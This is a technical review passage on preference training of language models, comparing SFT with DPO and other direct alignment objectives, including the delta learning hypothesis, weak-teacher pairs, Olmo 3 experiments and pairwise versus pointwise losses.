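To separate the effect of contrast from that of imitation, one can train the same model twice on the same preference pairs, once with SFT on the preferred answers and once with DPO on both answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) did this with preferred answers that were no better than the model's own. SFT made the model worse, while DPO made it better. *Olmo 3* later reported the same result for a reasoning model, although the preferred answers in that experiment came from a much stronger model.

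### The hypothesis and its first tests

Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer generated by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, an older model that ranks below both Llama models in the table. The scores are averages over eight tests covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, chat and code.

| Model | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
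|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

On IFEval alone, SFT lowered the larger model's score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1.

The delta learning hypothesis generalises this result. "Delta" means the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. The hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs improves the model beyond the level of the preferred answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already write and SFT on it therefore does not help.

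Geng and colleagues tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include them.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

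After DPO with three headings preferred to two, the model put almost every word in bold. This confirms the hypothesis, since no training answer had more than three headings. It also shows the danger of training on such pairs, which push the model in one direction without limiting how far it goes.

To test a more natural difference in quality, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the three results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

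The clearest example concerns GSM8K. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, and two smaller Llama models wrote the answers.

| Training of the student | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on answers by Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7 | 70.3 |
| SFT on answers by Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 44.4 | 46.4 |
| DPO, 3B's answers preferred to 1B's | 81.5 |

SFT on the 1B model's answers brought the student down almost to that model's level. SFT on the 3B model's answers left the student more than five points below the 3B model, so imitation did some harm beyond passing on that model's mistakes. The 5.5-point gain from DPO is several times the sampling error.

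### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler learner than a language model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution. Its correct label is 1 if the inner product $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ is positive and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector. A model is another vector that assigns labels by the same rule, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two vectors. If α is the cosine of that angle,

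$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\alpha}{\pi}$$

Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. The loss is the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities, without DPO's sigmoid or reference model. Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

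$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and the worse teacher, scaled to length 1. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.

The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. The student, whose own cosine is $\alpha_0$, improves at the start of training if

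$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student (also scaled to length 1) and of $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero for most teachers. Geng and colleagues calculate that with a student at 80% accuracy, teachers at 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student.

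The same example shows how small the improvement can be. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular to one another, the formulas give the student a peak accuracy of 80.2%. With unlimited training, the student would align with $v$ and its accuracy would fall to 57%, below both teachers. Imitating the better teacher would bring it to 70%. The theorem shows that a contrast between weak teachers can move the student in the right direction, but it does not explain a gain of 5.5 points on GSM8K.

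Its assumption about errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and probably share many mistakes. The warning about long training is more likely to apply, although DPO's shrinking weight should reduce the effect. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs for Olmo 3, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising.

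### Post-training an 8B model with weak answers

The original Tülu 3 recipe used answers to about 270,000 prompts from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose the better answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge. They also built sets from smaller Qwen models and from the two Llama models.

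They used length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's implicit reward, $\hat r_w$ or $\hat r_l$, by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\frac{\hat r_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_l}{|y_l|}\bigg)\bigg]$$

The delta learning experiments tried β values of 5 and 10 in a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens. The preferred answers by Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 709 tokens, and at that length β = 5 has the same effect as β = 0.007 in ordinary DPO, where 0.1 is usual. The division matters for these pairs because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Without it, thousands of repeated tokens in a rejected answer could dominate the margin.

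The table compares the student with the models that wrote the preferred answers.

| Model | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Student after DPO, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Student after DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 |
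| Student after DPO, Tülu 3's pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 |

The best weak pairs performed about as well as the Tülu 3 data. They scored 0.4 points higher, but this difference means little because Geng and colleagues chose the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers had also chosen among several. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its average score from 50.0 to 55.0. That model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

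The Qwen models that wrote the answers were "weak" on average, but both were better than the student at MATH. The student gained 11 points there but stayed far below Qwen 2.5 3B, so the gain does not show that it surpassed the answers it learnt from. GSM8K and IFEval provide better evidence of this. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost ten points below the student on GSM8K, yet its answers, paired with worse ones, raised the student's score by 3.8 points. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 7.3 points below the student, and the student's score rose by the same amount.

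Training on the contrast between a larger and a smaller model can make the student worse at tasks where the larger model is weaker. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After training on pairs of their responses, the student's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. It also fell with Tülu 3's pairs, to 79.1, so the prompts probably contributed as well.

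### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's gain grew with the difference in average rating between the two models up to about 0.55, and grew little beyond that. The original Tülu 3 pairs fit the same trend.

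DPO depended less on the quality of the preferred answers than SFT did. SFT helped only when the answers came from models stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger they were. With DPO, the gains levelled off once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. But the student had already been trained with SFT on strong data, some of it written by people or GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to learn from further imitation.

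The student got worse when trained on the two datasets that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this displacement is especially harmful here because both answers are much better than the student's own, so DPO makes good behaviour less likely. An objective such as APO-zero might prevent this, but their experiments covered only DPO and SimPO. On their best weak pairs, SimPO averaged 62.4, one point below DPO.

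Ettinger and colleagues had the same difficulty with pairs chosen by a judge when training the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. They replaced the older answer-writing models with better ones and the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1, but the average score was no higher than with the old data. They got gains by making the rejected answers worse.

| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average of 9 tests | MATH | IFEval |
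|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| Data made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Better authors and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Also weak authors, worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The Qwen pairs were much better for mathematics and the judged pairs for instruction following. Combining the two sets kept most of both advantages. About half of the combined set's three-point average lead over the judged pairs came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, so the lead was not spread evenly across the tests.

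### SFT and DPO on the same answers in Olmo 3

For the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out, much as Hugging Face had done for SmolLM3. In a control missing from the SmolLM3 experiments, they trained two copies of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, one with more SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers and the other with DPO on the pairs.

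| Test | Qwen3-32B | Olmo before | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 90.9 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 78.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of 10 tests | 83.2 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

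More SFT on the preferred answers lowered all ten scores, including the three not shown. DPO raised scores most in mathematics and code, but it lowered the IFEval score even more than SFT did. Contrast therefore clearly beat imitation for reasoning, but not for following checkable instructions.

DPO also lowered IFEval scores in the finished Olmo 3 Think models, by 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 at 32 billion. Scores on IFBench, which uses other constraints, fell by 1.7 and 2.6 points. The prompts or missing constraint checks may be partly responsible. For precise instruction-following prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only SFT answers that met the constraints, but they built the preference pairs from model size alone. Similar Qwen pairs raised SmolLM3's IFEval score sharply when every prompt came from an instruction-following set.

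DPO did not always improve mathematics either. It lowered the finished 7B Think model's score on the much easier MATH test from 94.4 to 92.4, averaged over three runs. For the Instruct model, which answers directly, DPO raised MATH from 65.1 to 79.6 and AIME 2025 from 7.2 to 20.4. Some of that gain probably came from writing longer solutions. Larger models tend to write more, so the pairs favoured longer answers. Scores on both tests were lower when Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between the two answers to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs.

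### Reinforcement learning after SFT or DPO

DPO's advantage would matter less if reinforcement learning produced the same gains without it, so Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model, once starting from the SFT version and once from the DPO version.

| Training | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
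| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the average more than RLVR did, and the two together gave the best result. But after RLVR, the model without DPO nearly caught up on some benchmarks. Its deficit shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8 on AIME 2025 and from 7.3 to 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The two models ended at about the same level on Omega, a mathematics test that resembles some of the RLVR training problems. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2, where RLVR barely improved scores.

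Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RLVR. In their table, though, the SFT model is ahead by 0.5 points on IFEval and 0.2 on ZebraLogic, differences too small to matter. The DPO model's overall lead is uncertain too, because each figure comes from one evaluation run. About a third of the 2.2-point difference in the final averages comes from GPQA, which has only a few hundred questions.

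RLVR repaired the damage DPO had done to instruction following, raising IFEval by 6.4 points, the largest single gain in that run. Scores on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points after RLVR. In this experiment, preference training contributed most to hard mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning contributed most to instruction following.

DPO may also help by giving RLVR more correct solutions to reinforce. The DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, even though its output was less varied, as measured by entropy. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO extended the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only making it more consistent on those it already solved sometimes. The evidence comes from 60 problems across two years of the competition.

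They also found that a preference-trained model that writes shorter answers can be the better starting point for RLVR. Limiting the length difference in the pairs had lowered the Instruct model's mathematics scores, but the model trained on these pairs performed better after RLVR. The 7B model could use at most 8,000 tokens per answer during RLVR, so a more concise model could do more within that limit.

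### Other explanations for the failure of SFT

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that SFT failed because Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the data Olmo had already seen. Qwen3-32B scored above Olmo on all ten tests, so its ability cannot be the reason, but the way the answers were selected may be. Much of Olmo's earlier SFT data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the developers had checked many of the code and instruction-following answers with programs. Qwen3-32B's answers were not checked for correctness in a comparable way. After more than two million SFT examples, training on more answers that are unchecked and somewhat different in style could do more harm than good.

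The experiment therefore shows that one more round of imitation failed, but not whether contrast would have beaten imitation earlier in training. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both SFT and DPO on Nemotron-8B, another reasoning model. One epoch of SFT on mathematical solutions by a weak reasoning model, s1-7B, made it worse, but SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions made it better. DPO improved it by similar amounts whether the pairs contrasted s1-7B's answers with s1-3B's or DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions with its incorrect ones. So imitation can still help a reasoning model if the answers are good enough and add something to its earlier training.

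The answers' similar style may explain why contrast worked here when it had failed on the Stronger Preferred dataset. As with SmolLM3's pairs, both answers came from the same model family and neither came from the student, so they should have differed mainly in quality. They could still have differed in length, repetition or whether they were finished.

The pairs generated by Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B had such surface differences. The rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the preferred ones 777, and Geng and colleagues think the smaller model's repetition caused the gap. DPO could have improved the student partly by teaching it not to repeat itself. Geng and colleagues also found pairs in which only the preferred answer was correct or only the preferred answer gave reasons. They did not measure how much each kind of difference contributed to the student's improvement.

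Lee and colleagues tested the effect of correctness separately. They used Nemotron-4B to generate both answers in every pair, and trained Nemotron-8B on each of the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers to the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on mathematics, and all four combinations improved its score, even when it was trained to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, at 73.0%, while the worst combination, with both answers incorrect, reached 71.9%.

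They infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final result. But reversed pairs also produced a gain, so DPO may have helped partly through some general effect of training on these problems. The 1.1-point range is too small to decide between the two explanations. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preferences in their experiments, the gain disappeared, which supports the contrast explanation, though that gain was also small.

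When Lee and colleagues used increasingly strong models to write the preferred answers but kept s1-3B for the rejected ones, mathematics scores changed little, while science and code scores rose. Selecting individual pairs was a more efficient way to get a strong contrast. A judge model rated how well each step followed from the one before, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in these ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

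### UltraMix and the effect of the data alone

These comparisons suggest that the choice of pairs matters a great deal even when the loss stays the same. Before building UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues measured this directly by training the same two SFT models on each of five public preference datasets, using DPO with identical settings. One dataset is called ORPO, after a preference objective, but here it only supplies pairs for DPO. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

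| Preference data | Average of 14 tests | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 12.1 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 20.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 18.8 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 15.1 | 70.7 |

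With the same objective, the change in IFEval ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the dataset. Tülu 3's pairs also had the best average on Qwen 2.5 7B. All five datasets improved IFEval on that model, so the effect of the data also depended on the starting model. The datasets differ in size as well as content, and a larger one means more training steps.

Djuhera and colleagues then checked the recorded preferences with a reward model, whose rankings matched only 70 to 80% of them in every dataset except the code pairs. The rest are not necessarily wrong, since reward models also make mistakes. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the preferences based on model size, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9 against 63.4. DPO can evidently work with some reversed pairs if the preferred answers are better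 on average.

Still, Djuhera and colleagues found that reversed pairs lowered performance, and they excluded them from UltraMix, the dataset that outperformed Tülu 3's on SmolLM3. Neither a good prompt nor a large difference in reward was a sufficient criterion, because a well-written prompt can have two equally good answers and a large difference can come from a prompt with little training value.

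## Eight objectives tuned alike, pairwise against pointwise

Djuhera and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed the data, whereas Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight objectives on the same models and pairs in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The objectives included DPO, SimPO and APO-zero, and they tuned β and the learning rate for each. Most of the advantages that earlier papers had reported over DPO disappeared. The remaining difference was between pairwise objectives, whose loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and pointwise objectives, which score each answer separately. APO-zero is pointwise, so the comparison also bears on whether anchoring helps.

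### Five more losses

DPO and SimPO are pairwise. Of the other five objectives, three use the implicit reward $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \tfrac12\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_w-\hat r_l}{\beta}\Big) + \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big[\big(\hat r_w-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(\hat r_l+\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

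IPO (identity preference optimisation) is pairwise and aims for a reward margin of ½. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) gives each answer its own target, a reward of ½ for the preferred one and −½ for the rejected one, and enforces these targets with squared terms. It also contains a pairwise term, but at β = 0.0003, its best setting on Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients of the squared terms are initially thousands of times larger, so it is reasonable to count it as pointwise. NCA (noise contrastive alignment) is also pointwise, and moves the preferred answer's reward towards log 2, about 0.69, while pushing the rejected answer's reward down without limit.

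Models A and B from the earlier example, which have the same DPO loss, show the difference. Model A made the preferred answer more likely, while model B made both answers much less likely. With β = 0.1, the losses are:

| Objective | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| IPO | 25.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.100 | −0.071 |
| NCA | 1.386 | 1.296 | 1.580 |
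| Cal-DPO | 50.7 | 18.0 | 306.0 |

NCA and Cal-DPO rank model B below the untrained model, but APO-zero does not. NCA and Cal-DPO are therefore also anchored objectives, and in this example they are stricter than APO-zero.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) need no reference model. If $p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, their score is the logarithm of its odds, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. ORPO compares the two scores, and ASFT treats them separately:

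$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

With β = 1, the ASFT loss simplifies to $-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens, and the second penalises the model for giving the rejected answer a high probability.

### Giving every objective the same start

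The original ORPO and ASFT add an SFT term to these losses, have no β, and train a base model in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage, as in the usual DPO recipe, and added β to both losses. They first tested the separate stage on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers | 6.7 | 3.5 |
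| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without the SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Separating the two stages made ORPO about as good as DPO. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 10 points. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they added such a term to SimPO, although its arithmetic score improved. ASFT also did better without the term, scoring 16.4 instead of 11.4.

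The first row comes closest in the paper to testing imitation, because SFT there used the same preferred answers as DPO. But the DPO model had already been through that SFT stage and then received another pass through the data. A proper control would have given the SFT model another pass too. In the main chat experiments, SFT used a different dataset, UltraChat, so the gains over SFT include whatever the model learned just from seeing UltraFeedback's answers. Unlike the controls by Geng and colleagues and by Ettinger and colleagues, this comparison does not isolate the effect of contrast.

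SFT did not need much data. After SFT on a tenth of UltraChat, about 21,000 conversations, the objectives reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 scores they reached after SFT on the full dataset.

### How much tuning mattered

For each objective, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

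Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summarisation by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, and ORPO's by 7.0 points, to 90.2%. The baseline for both was the best learning rate at β = 1. Testing ASFT only at that setting would have greatly understated its performance.

The best β for a single objective also varied widely across tasks and models. For DPO it was 0.05 on summarisation and 0.003 on chat with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.1 on mathematics with a Qwen model of similar size. APO-zero did best on chat at 0.003 to 0.01, far below the 0.1 that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used throughout and that Hugging Face chose for SmolLM3. Comparing objectives at one shared β can therefore favour whichever objective that value suits.

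### Summaries and chat answers

For summarisation, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries of 500 posts with the reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. After preference training, APO-zero won the most at 92.6% and DPO won 91.2%, a difference of seven posts. Every objective except ASFT scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. Each win rate has a sampling error of more than one point, so these differences are too small to rank the objectives within that range.

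The chat models went through SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Objective | Type | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
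| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored similarly across objectives. On the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise objective beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Within the pairwise group, the two objectives without a reference model did about as well as the two that use one. SimPO's 0.8-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is much smaller than the leads Meng and colleagues first reported.

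The order was the same on Mistral 7B. IPO had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, 24.5%, and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score, 22.3%. Some gaps were narrow, though, with SimPO at 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and Cal-DPO at 22.5%.

These Mistral results are stronger evidence because the first version of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reported the split only on Llama models, so the later experiments could have contradicted it. Kimi K2.5, a judge from a different developer than the GPT judges, also scored the pairwise models higher on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.22 to 5.52 for the pairwise models and from 4.96 to 5.16 for the pointwise models.

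### The permutation test

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the split could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight objectives into two groups of four. For each division, they calculated the difference between the two groups' average scores, then counted how many divisions gave a difference at least as large as the one between the pairwise and pointwise groups. The actual division always counts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. A test reaches this value when the four pairwise objectives take the first four places.

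The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.014 on all four measures: AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled and raw win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench. The smaller model also reached 0.014 on the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but had 0.057 on the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 on MT-Bench.

The pairwise lead on Arena-Hard was 1.4 points on the small model and 4.9 on the large one, yet both gave a p-value of 0.014, because the p-value does not measure the size of the gap. The four measures are not independent evidence, because they score the same trained models. The test cannot show that the pairwise form caused the difference, since the objectives in the two groups differ in other ways too.

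The choice of settings also raises doubt, because each score is an objective's best result and the search for settings appears to have used the same tests as the final scores. To show that no objective had won through one lucky setting, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each objective's scores from its three best settings. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the lowest pairwise average on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.7, for ORPO, and the highest pointwise average was 22.8, for Cal-DPO. Every pairwise objective therefore still scored higher than every pointwise one, but ORPO no longer led DPO.

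The range of learning rates may also have been too narrow. On the same model, APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tried, 3 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 10⁻⁶. A wider search could have improved either group. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had trained APO-zero at 2 × 10⁻⁷, just below this range, though for many more epochs.

### Mathematics

Accuracy in mathematics can be measured without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on part of UltraInteract, a dataset of worked solutions, using about 78,000 examples for SFT and 53,000 preference pairs. They averaged accuracy over six tests, with at least eight attempts per problem and four random seeds.

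| Objective | Type | 7B, mean | 14B, mean | 14B, GSM8K | 14B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 13.4 | 19.4 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| SFT only | – | 22.2 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | 30.2 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 30.0 | 32.3 | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 28.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 29.7 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | 28.4 | 30.8 | 87.2 | 50.5 |
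| NCA | pointwise | 28.6 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 29.4 | 31.0 | 87.6 | 51.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 29.0 | 30.8 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Every objective improved on SFT by more than 6 points, while the average gap between the two groups was 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion. For mathematics, preference training on these pairs therefore mattered several times more than the choice of loss. As in the chat experiments, no model received more SFT on the preferred solutions, so some of the gain could come from imitating them.

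The groups overlapped on the smaller model, where two pointwise objectives, Cal-DPO and ASFT, beat the pairwise SimPO. On the larger model, all four pairwise objectives beat all four pointwise ones. That difference came mainly from harder tests such as MATH-500, on which the pairwise objectives led by 3.8 points. On GSM8K, the group averages were only 0.3 points apart.

The means hide a loss on the hardest problems. Every trained 7-billion-parameter model scored below the base model on both years of AIME:

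| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| After SFT | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| After SFT and APO-zero | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the drop came from SFT, and preference training recovered only part of it. The scores are tiny, since 2.9% is less than one problem out of 30, but the direction is the same for all eight objectives. The base model scores only 22.3% on GSM8K at this size, probably because it has trouble with the answer format as well as with arithmetic. Training may therefore have taught the model to present solutions to easy problems properly while making it slightly worse at solving hard ones.

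Further experiments changed how two scores, AlphaPO's and the forward-KL score, entered the loss, but kept each score the same. This is a cleaner test than comparing the two groups. AlphaPO's score is based on a power of the length-normalised probability, and the forward-KL score comes from a variant of DPO that uses a different measure of divergence. The table also includes ORPO and ASFT, which share the odds score.

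| Score | Qwen2.5 size | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 7B | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| | 14B | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 7B | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| | 14B | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 7B | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| | 14B | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons. Most of the gaps on the 7-billion-parameter model are close to the 0.1 to 0.4 point variation between seeds. The seeds seem to vary only the sampling of answers, so the variation between training runs could be larger. The consistency across three scores is still good evidence that the pairwise form itself helps on the larger model.

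### The cost of shifting both scores

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap with what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to all answers to a prompt. Pairwise losses, like DPO's, do not change when the scores of both answers in a pair shift equally. Pointwise losses usually do, so part of the training goes into moving both scores up or down together.

Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one, so the pair is already in the right order. DPO pushes the preferred reward up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.12. APO-zero pushes the preferred reward up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected one down with 0.20, a net downward push of 0.15. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this adjustment takes up capacity that the model could have used to learn pairs it still gets wrong.

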